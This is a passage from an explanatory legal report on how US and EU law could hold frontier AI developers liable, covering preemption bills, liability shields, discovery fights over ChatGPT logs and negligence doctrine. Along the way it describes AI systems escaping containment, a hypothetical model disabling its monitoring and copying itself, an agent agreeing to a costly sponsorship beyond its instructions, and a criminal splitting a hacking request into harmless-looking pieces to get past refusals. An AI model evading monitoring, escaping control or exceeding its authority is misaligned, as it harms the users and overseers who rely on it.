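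Private arbitration agreements don't stop public enforcers from suing. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that the EEOC could seek damages for a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency hadn't signed it. If every developer adopted arbitration clauses, attorneys general could still sue on behalf of users who couldn't sue for themselves.

### Federal bills that would displace state law

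Congress could remove both users' and bystanders' claims by preempting state law. Judges usually presume that Congress didn't intend to displace state injury law unless it said so clearly, so the wording of each bill matters.

The most detailed proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still apply laws that don't target AI developers, so an ordinary negligence claim should survive. A state law making AI developers strictly liable for accidents would probably survive too, because it wouldn't require them to disclose, audit or report anything. The Act would be more likely to block a state law that let citizens sue over missing safety reports.

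The bill would give the outside auditors far more protection than it gives the developers. If an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't get discovery until the judge ruled on any motion to dismiss. An auditor that followed the government's rules would automatically be protected from liability.

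Without some legal protection, few firms would agree to audit a model, since a single missed flaw could bankrupt them. But that protection would mean that only the government could discipline a careless auditor, mainly by taking away its license. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that the audit market will take years to develop and that preempting state law would leave "a serious hole in regulatory oversight" of AI models.

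LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23. One of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). She released it as a discussion draft on October 7. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

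Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk. It would expressly preserve the common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence, according to the National Law Review. Under the draft, developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, as summarized by Blackburn's office. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*.

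The effect of the Senate negotiators' proposal is harder to predict. Stan reported in mid-September that they had published no text. It was therefore unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the proposed duty of care, or whether overriding "state AI laws" would also override state injury law as applied to AI.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

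### Bills that would shield developers

Some legislators want to protect developers directly from injury claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which was introduced in June 2025 and has also not become law, covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. According to PYMNTS, a developer would get immunity for the tool's errors only if it published key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, people could still sue over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

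The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. That makes sense when one doctor is careless. But if the same tool misreads a certain kind of scan in a thousand hospitals, patients could sue a thousand doctors, none of whom can fix the tool, while the developer would have less reason to fix it.

States have also considered shields. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defense against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model, but it stalled in committee that year. In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a 2026 bill to protect frontier developers from liability for disasters such as the death of 100 people. Developers would have had to publish safety reports, and would have lost the protection if they caused the disaster recklessly or on purpose. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI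 bill, SB 315.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, has written a template for legislators to adopt. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, even if the victims can't prove a defect. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

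### Trading certification for protection

Ball (2025) makes the most developed argument for a legal shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several competing private regulators. A developer could choose to join one, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could bring a tort claim against the developer over harm caused by its customers' misuse of its models.

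The protection wouldn't cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't block claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over an agent that escaped during OpenAI's testing. If the commission revoked a regulator's license for negligence, every developer that used that regulator would lose its protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator.

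Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. A general-purpose AI model has so many possible uses that its developer could be sued over almost anything people do with it. Ball also expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran partly on an Anthropic model, and Ball thinks a person harmed by Manus would probably sue Anthropic no matter who was most at fault. Like Kevin Frazier, he distrusts judges without technical expertise, and he fears that one bad ruling could set back the American AI industry in its competition with China.

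The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use it. Ball himself lists monitoring among the safeguards that developers should adopt. He also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their customers and neighbors gave up the right to bring some lawsuits, but a regulator still oversaw the companies.

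Ball's plan would provide private regulators as well as immunity, so it is a more serious offer than immunity alone. But the regulators would have to be competent from the start, because a bystander hurt by a customer's misuse could sue only the customer, who might be anonymous or broke, unless the developer had been grossly negligent. To use that exception, the bystander would have to find out what the developer had done. Legislators could reduce the risk to bystanders by delaying the immunity until the regulators had shown they were competent, though developers would then have less reason to join.

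As a compromise, Ball suggests that certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove. Alternatively, the full protection could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Ball has since drafted a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its stated aims include reinforcing the common law as a way to govern AI, alongside a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

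## What plaintiffs can find out from an AI developer

A plaintiff who gets past standing, arbitration and any legal shield still has to write a complaint, usually before seeing any of the developer's records. If a worm destroys a dentist's patient files, the dentist knows when the computer failed and perhaps what a technician found on it, but any record of how the worm escaped is on the developer's servers.

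### Facts before discovery

For fifty years, federal judges were supposed to dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts could entitle the plaintiff to win. The Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case against telephone companies, and extended it to all federal civil cases in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A complaint must now contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Judges first set aside allegations that merely assert a conclusion, then use "judicial experience and common sense" to decide whether the rest is plausible. *Conclusory Pleading on the U.S. Courts of Appeals After Iqbal* explains that the Court gave the cost of discovery as a reason for the change.

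If the dentist simply alleges that the company contained its model carelessly, the judge will ignore the allegation. Specific facts would help, such as that the worm's code carried the company's internal labels or that the company reported an escape to the state that week. But the dentist may have no way to learn either fact before discovery. *Locking the Doors to Discovery?* (Gelbach 2012) recounts that critics call this a Catch-22. Investors who allege fraud face an even stricter pleading requirement.

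A plaintiff with money and knowledge of the industry can still lack the facts it needs about a developer. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through engineers who had left xAI. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit without letting xAI revise its complaint a second time. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) adds that xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take the secrets. xAI could investigate its own former staff, but the missing facts were about OpenAI. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, but at this stage a court can't always tell an innocent defendant from one that has hidden its conduct well.

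The best-known study of the new rule, *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011), compared 2006 with 2010 in 23 federal district courts that handle about half of the country's federal civil cases. It left out prisoners and people without lawyers. Defendants asked for dismissal more often in 2010, but judges were no more likely to grant a final dismissal, except in disputes over mortgages. Hoffman replies in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure* that, by the study's own figures, a plaintiff was twice as likely to face a motion to dismiss after *Iqbal*.

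Gelbach explains why companies' success rate can stay the same even when a new rule has a large effect. Suppose companies challenge 100 complaints and defeat 50 under the old rule, then challenge 200 and defeat 100 under the new one. The success rate is still 50 percent, but twice as many plaintiffs have lost before discovery. Other people may never sue, and they don't appear in the figures.

Using the same data, Gelbach estimated that the new rule hurt the plaintiff in at least 15.4 percent of challenged employment discrimination cases, by preventing either discovery or a settlement. The minimum was 18.1 percent for other civil rights cases and 21.5 percent for most other kinds. Gelbach couldn't tell whether these were mainly cases in which the defendant held the crucial facts. AI developers usually hold the crucial facts in injury claims against them, so the rule probably hurts those claims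 more than average.

California's state courts are somewhat easier for plaintiffs. Plaintiffs there also have to state facts, but judges accept less detail when the defendant knows more than the plaintiff, and plaintiffs can usually request documents before the judge rules on the complaint. Federal judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled, and in securities fraud cases a statute generally requires them to.

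### What a plaintiff can ask for

Once discovery opens, the plaintiff can demand documents, send written questions and take sworn testimony from employees. Each request must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs its cost against the importance of the issues, the money at stake, and each side's resources and access to the information.

Suppose the dentist lost $20,000 and wants two years of the safety team's messages, which would cost the developer $500,000 to search and review. That looks excessive for a claim that size, but the developer has nearly all the evidence and far more money, and the same flaw may have damaged millions of other machines. A judge might limit the search to the messages of five employees in the month of the escape. A class action would justify a wider search because more money would be at stake.

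The developer can withhold confidential legal advice and much of what it prepares for litigation. It may therefore ask lawyers to run the investigation after an accident and then refuse to share the findings. Courts don't always allow this. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the judge found that the bank would have needed a very similar one for its business anyway.

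Trade secrets get less protection than legal advice. A judge will usually order a company to disclose them under certain conditions if the other side needs them. In software cases, the plaintiff's experts often have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a room the defendant controls. A judge could let experts test an AI model in the same way, though someone would have to pay for the computing power.

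### What the public gets to see

A protective order limits what the plaintiff's side may do with the documents it receives. Lawyers on both sides usually agree on one early because it makes the defendant less likely to fight every request. The dentist's lawyer might then read a test report showing that the model escapes once in every 200 runs, but need the judge's permission to tell the press, other victims or a regulator.

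The public has a stronger claim to documents that a party files with the court, especially in a trial or in a motion that could decide the case. A company that wants the judge to seal such a document has to justify the secrecy. But most documents from discovery are never filed, and a settlement can prevent the rest from being filed. R Street's complaint that other companies learn little from lawsuits applies here.

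Settlement terms can be secret even from other parties in the case, so an ordinary user has little chance of seeing them. SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, then settled with Apple in September 2026. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to learn the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

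A few states limit secrecy in litigation. Florida forbids its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A similar law in California, home to several leading developers, would cover more AI cases.

### The records an injury claim needs

| Evidence | Who has it | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | The developer, and sometimes outside testers. The public gets summaries. | In California, five years for anything the developer removes from a published safety document |
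| Chat and agent logs | The developer. Users can see their own chats. | Mostly up to the company. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. |
| Incident reports | The developer and the state that received them | Depends on each state's rules. California exempts them from its public records law. |
| Training decisions | The developer | Mostly up to the company |
| Internal warnings | The developer. Former employees may remember them. | Mostly up to the company |

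Test results are the easiest evidence to identify, because developers publish summaries with most new models and a plaintiff can ask for the records behind a particular figure. Training decisions are harder to reconstruct, because no single document is likely to explain why a model turned out as it did, and the evidence may be scattered among code changes, experiment records and messages.

Some developers have promised to keep more records and model data than American law requires. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to keep their model documentation for ten years after release. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. With those weights, an expert could retest the version that caused the harm rather than a later version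 with the fault fixed.

A company may usually delete records under its normal policy until it reasonably expects a lawsuit, after which it must keep the relevant ones. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted when it should have saved them. He told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google, and Google lost. For electronic records, federal rules allow that penalty only when a party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The penalty wouldn't help the dentist if identifying the developer took a year and the logs had by then been deleted on a routine schedule.

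### The fight over ChatGPT logs

Copyright plaintiffs have made the most progress in getting records from a frontier developer. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of training its models on the paper's articles without permission, and other newspapers and authors brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT so they could see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, a requirement that lasted until September.

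That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds but failed to explain how users were at risk, given the protective order in the case. The logs cover December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025).

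OpenAI offered instead to search the logs itself and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that proposal in January 2026. Other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang thought sufficient to protect privacy: the removal of identifying details, a protective order, and the use of a sample of 20 million logs from the tens of billions OpenAI held.

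A random sample of 20 million conversations could be very useful in an injury case. If a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, the sample should contain about 20 examples, which could show that the bad answer one patient received was part of a pattern. If the chatbot gives that advice only once in 100 million conversations, the sample probably won't contain any examples.

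In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million more logs, which date from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She put off deciding whether to penalize the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for penalties again. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says the newspapers are trying to invade its users' privacy, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

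These orders show that a court can force a frontier developer to disclose records on a scale that would suit a regulator. But the first large order came almost two years after the Times sued, and it took large publishers with a lot of money at stake to get it. Few injured individuals could sustain such a lawsuit unless many sued together.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its commitment to remain a nonprofit. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

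More than 100 documents became public before the trial, including texts, emails and diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails*. The news agency UNB reports that the trial revealed internal disputes, some of which were satirized online.

Some of the testimony concerned safety. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she described him as telling different people opposite things. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety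 record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

This is the kind of internal warning an injured person would want, and a published safety plan wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI's lawyers also tested it on cross-examination, where they got a former employee who had testified about the company's safety record to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control and profit from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

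Yet the evidence came out because the world's richest person was suing a competitor over its corporate structure, not because anyone had designed the case to examine safety. The public learned of the events about three years after they happened. An inspector would have wanted to know about a skipped safety review before the release.

### Discovery as a form of regulation

In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) argues that discovery gives private plaintiffs an investigative power similar to an agency's power to demand records. Congress relies on private suits to enforce many statutes, and those suits would fail if plaintiffs couldn't investigate. According to The Regulatory Review, Noll and Norris estimate that half to two-thirds of federal civil cases include a claim under a statute, and that private parties bring roughly 95 percent of them.

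Zambrano's main example is a suit by Disney's shareholders over a $140 million payment to a departing executive. The suit produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts, and Disney won at trial in 2005. But Disney and several competitors reformed how their boards worked because of what the documents showed, and the case also informed new SEC rules. A lawsuit can therefore change an industry even if the plaintiff loses. Internal documents from tobacco companies helped change that industry on a larger scale.

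*Discovery as Regulation* proposes that judges compare the cost of discovery with the cost of an agency investigation, not only with the plaintiff's loss, and allow broader discovery where a statute depends more on private suits. Two federal judges have suggested nearly the opposite, allowing no discovery in cases worth less than $500,000, which would end the dentist's case. There is little evidence on which side is right about costs, because researchers know little about what happens in discovery in different types of cases, as *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) points out.

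The argument is less helpful for AI because it rests on a choice by Congress to let private people enforce a statute, and no legislature has made that choice for frontier safety. The dentist would sue for ordinary negligence, so a judge would have less reason to order disclosure for the public's benefit. Musk's case also shows how much depends on luck. Disney's competitors could copy its reforms because the documents became public, but many AI cases will probably settle under a protective order.

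### Models with no outside victim

An agency can investigate before anyone is injured. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency with investigative powers may demand records just to make sure a company is obeying the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews a new drug's trial results before anyone can sell it. No federal agency has comparable powers over the safety of frontier models, though the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

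The difference is greatest for models that a developer does not release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

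Suppose such a model disables its monitoring software, copies itself to another of the company's machines and runs there for a day before engineers notice. Nobody outside the company has lost anything, so nobody can sue and obtain the engineers' report through discovery, even though it might be the best available warning of a later disaster. If the model reaches someone else's servers, as OpenAI's agent did in July, the victim can demand that report, but only after the harm has occurred.

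Public oversight already does slightly better. California requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The companies write these summaries and the public can't see them, but officials receive them even if nothing has gone wrong.

Shareholders can ask to inspect the records of a Delaware corporation, such as Anthropic, even if they have not been injured. They need a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal records such as board minutes and the materials directors received, so an inspection would probably not reveal a warning that engineers never sent to the board.

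Even an injured plaintiff may get no evidence about a model that serves the military. The federal government can step into a private lawsuit to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force refuse without showing it to the judge. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no important technical secrets. An agency whose staff had security clearances could read such a report without making it public.

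### Europe's answer to missing evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. Most European countries have nothing like American discovery, but under the directive, an injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets.

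If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Even after full disclosure, the claimant can get a presumption by showing that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever is at issue, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

If the man with diabetes whose chatbot told him to halve his insulin lived in Spain, he would have the conversation and his hospital records. If the developer then refused a court's order to produce its tests of medical advice, he would no longer have to prove the defect that those tests might have revealed. An American judge can impose a similar penalty on a company that defies a discovery order, but American law has no general rule that helps a plaintiff who gets all the documents and still can't explain the model. American plaintiffs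 will usually get more documents, but European plaintiffs' cases should suffer less from what the documents leave out.

The directive doesn't help plaintiffs learn about internal models, because a company isn't liable under it for a product it never put on the market or into service. It also covers only certain losses by individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all.

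In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives, only one of which became law, as part of a growing recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their claims.

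Member states have until December 9 to write the product directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so they may have to rely on older rules that lack the directive's new help with evidence.

The directive would not help a dentist in Munich, even with Germany's law in place, because the worm came from a model that the developer was still testing and the lost files were professional records. The dentist would have to prove fault under ordinary German law, without the presumptions in the withdrawn proposal.

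## Proving that an AI developer caused an injury

After obtaining the developer's records, a plaintiff who claims negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is one for which courts award damages.

Suppose a criminal opens an account with an AI developer under a false name. The model refuses to help him break into computers, so he poses as a security tester and divides the job into pieces that look harmless. The model finds a weak point in a hospital's network and writes software that locks the hospital's files. Ambulances have to go elsewhere for three days. One takes a stroke patient to a hospital 40 minutes farther away, and she suffers permanent brain damage. The first hospital spends $6 million on repairs and loses $4 million in income. The police never find the criminal, so the patient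 and the hospital both sue the developer.

### Duty

Companies generally owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably injure, which helps an injured person suing a developer. But judges make exceptions, especially for companies that sold something ordinary to a customer who misused it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites the rule that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have a driver's license. A developer would ask for a similar exception. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse, though he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty.

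The hospital has a harder case because negligence law gives little protection against purely financial losses. In 2019, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. The leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The hospital would argue that locked files are damaged property, but courts are split on that question.

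Ramakrishnan worries about similar gaps. A careless developer's AI sales agent might defraud a customer, or its chatbot might severely distress a child through sexualized conversation. Under existing negligence rules, the developer would probably not be liable in either case. He proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

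### How a jury would judge the developer's care

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if

B < P · L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose closer monitoring of accounts would cut the yearly chance of a hospital attack from 10 percent to 4 percent, and an average attack does $30 million of harm. Monitoring is then worth $1.8 million a year. A developer that could have bought it for $1 million was negligent, but one that would have had to spend $3 million was not. If the true chances were 1 percent and 0.4 percent, monitoring would be worth only $180,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so jurors are likely to look for a simpler yardstick.

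One possible standard for judging a developer's care is what other developers do. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand upheld a ruling against the owner of two tugboats that had missed a storm warning because they lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be careless. This matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies could all skip the same precaution.

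The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A plaintiff's expert could tell the jury that a developer ignored it, and a developer that followed it could argue that doing so shows care. But the framework mostly describes processes, such as identifying risks and assigning responsibility for them. It doesn't specify how many suspicious requests should lead a company to block an account.

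A company's own safety policy may be more specific. Suppose the developer's policy requires staff to review any account that triggers three hacking warnings in a day, and the logs record nine from the criminal's account that day and no review. The jury could understand that failure with little help from experts. California's highest court held in 1968 that jurors could consider a police department's own driving rules in a suit over a collision with a police car. Courts usually treat internal rules as evidence and not as the legal standard, because otherwise a company whose policy went beyond its legal duties would be worse off than one with no policy.

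A policy might also help create a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking. Under that doctrine, a company that takes on protecting people must do it carefully, at least if its carelessness increases the danger or someone relies on its protection.

Breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if legislators wrote the statute to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The state frontier laws may be less useful here than they seem, because a developer can violate them without causing the injury. For example, a developer that reported an earlier incident two days late broke the law, but the delay probably didn't cause the break-in to the hospital's network.

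Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way. Under his "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, a plaintiff could get to a jury by showing what the model did, with no further evidence of carelessness. One of his suggested tests for a malfunction is whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. That test would help the family of a child whom a chatbot had urged toward suicide. It might not help the stroke patient, because a human contractor might not have committed a crime if the criminal had fooled him into thinking the work was an authorized security test.

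### Whether carelessness made the difference

The patient must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the attack, not just that the criminal used the model. If experts think better safeguards would have had a 60 percent chance of stopping this criminal, she can recover all her damages, but if they think the chance was 40 percent, she gets nothing. A developer could therefore leave out a safeguard that would have stopped 40 percent of such attacks and, if every case looked alike, pay damages for none of them.

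The developer will also say that the criminal could have managed without its model. He might have written the software himself, bought it from another criminal or used a competitor's model. This defense is weak if the criminal was a novice who had failed at two earlier attacks and strong if he was an experienced hacker. Here nobody has found the criminal, so the best evidence of his skill may be his conversation with the model. The defense also lets each developer use its competitors' weak safeguards to excuse its own.

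Then the patient has to show that the attack caused her brain damage. In 2020, a woman died after a ransomware attack diverted her ambulance from a hospital in Düsseldorf to another city. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. A stroke patient has better evidence, since doctors know how quickly brain tissue dies without treatment, but she would still need experts to estimate how much damage the 40-minute delay caused.

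Courts traditionally held that a deliberate crime by someone else broke the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. They now generally make an exception if the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores broken locks after a series of burglaries can be held partly liable for the next one. Frontier developers' safety policies list cyberattacks among the dangers they address, so the developers would struggle to argue that the hospital attack was unforeseeable.

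The developer could argue that nobody foresaw this particular route to the injury. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that some scholars would require only that the general class of failure be foreseeable. Yao agrees that this test helps to establish a duty but finds it of little use for dividing blame among several parties. It also matters how new the criminal's trick was. If he invented it that night, a careful developer might also have missed it, but if it had been circulating online for months, the jury may ask why it still worked.

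### Which company pays

The case is different if the developer has published the model's weights. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. Suppose an anonymous programmer does the same to a newer model, a hosting company offers the result online, and the criminal uses it against the hospital. The developer never dealt with the criminal and had no account to monitor or block.

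The patient would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless. The developer can reply that the programmer is to blame. Ramakrishnan is sympathetic to that defense in his example of a university that badly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. He doesn't think the original developer should pay unless it had reason to distrust the university. But a developer that releases weights publicly can be nearly certain that someone will remove the safeguards. The patient's bigger problem is causation, because if equally capable models were already free to download, keeping this one private might not have prevented the injury.

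The hosting company is easier to sue if it knew what it was offering. The hospital may share the blame if it left a known flaw unrepaired for months. Suppose the judge accepts that the hospital can recover its $10 million loss, and a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the criminal, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the hospital. In some states, the developer would owe $3 million. In California, where each defendant can be liable for all of a plaintiff's financial loss except the plaintiff's own share, it could owe $8 million.

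Blame is harder to divide when an agent exceeds its instructions. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. California's AB 316 prevents a company from escaping liability just because its AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't determine how much the user and the developer should each pay. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find the point where the agent left its assigned task. By that method, the user authorized the outreach but not the sponsorship.

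### Negligence compared with stricter rules

The patient could avoid some of these problems if the court applied a stricter rule than negligence.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show about the developer | It took too little care | Its model is a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings | Its activity is abnormally dangerous |
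| Developer's likely reply | A careful company could have been fooled too | The model is a service, and the criminal misused it | Most people use the model harmlessly |
| Could the rule cover a model used only inside the company? | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |

She would have to prove causation under all three.

The best argument for product liability is that the developer knows far more about the design than the injured person does. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Bystanders can sue too. But Ramakrishnan points out that no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. Product liability also fits badly when a company never sold the model, for example when thieves steal its weights. He adds that product liability focuses jurors on the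 finished product, when the failure may have been in how the company tested or guarded the model.

Courts call an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and if it isn't in common use. Gabriel Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, which fits the first part of the test. The developer would argue that AI fails the second part because millions of people use chatbots. If strict liability did apply, a criminal's involvement might not protect the developer. In 1978, Alaska's highest court held the owners of an explosives storage site strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide their theft.

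Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would cover too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, and a developer that had to pay might stop offering the lessons to everyone else. Under negligence, a court can consider how the lessons benefit other users. Negligence also covers escaped internal models, stolen weights and careless releases without requiring a new category for each.

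This argument is persuasive against strict liability for all misuse, but less so when the model itself behaves badly. In those cases, Ramakrishnan is closer to Weil than he first appears. He finds it plausible that a family should recover damages without proving fault if a chatbot actively encouraged a relative's suicide. The hospital attack falls between misuse and model misbehavior, because the criminal wanted the harm but the model did much of the work.

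Ramakrishnan doesn't offer negligence as a substitute for an agency. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he worries that fear of liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, and he thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately fix this. He therefore calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to check that developers are looking for risks and reducing them.

### The chatbot injury suits

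The first important tests of these rules involve chatbots and vulnerable users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualized relationship and that the company had failed to protect him.

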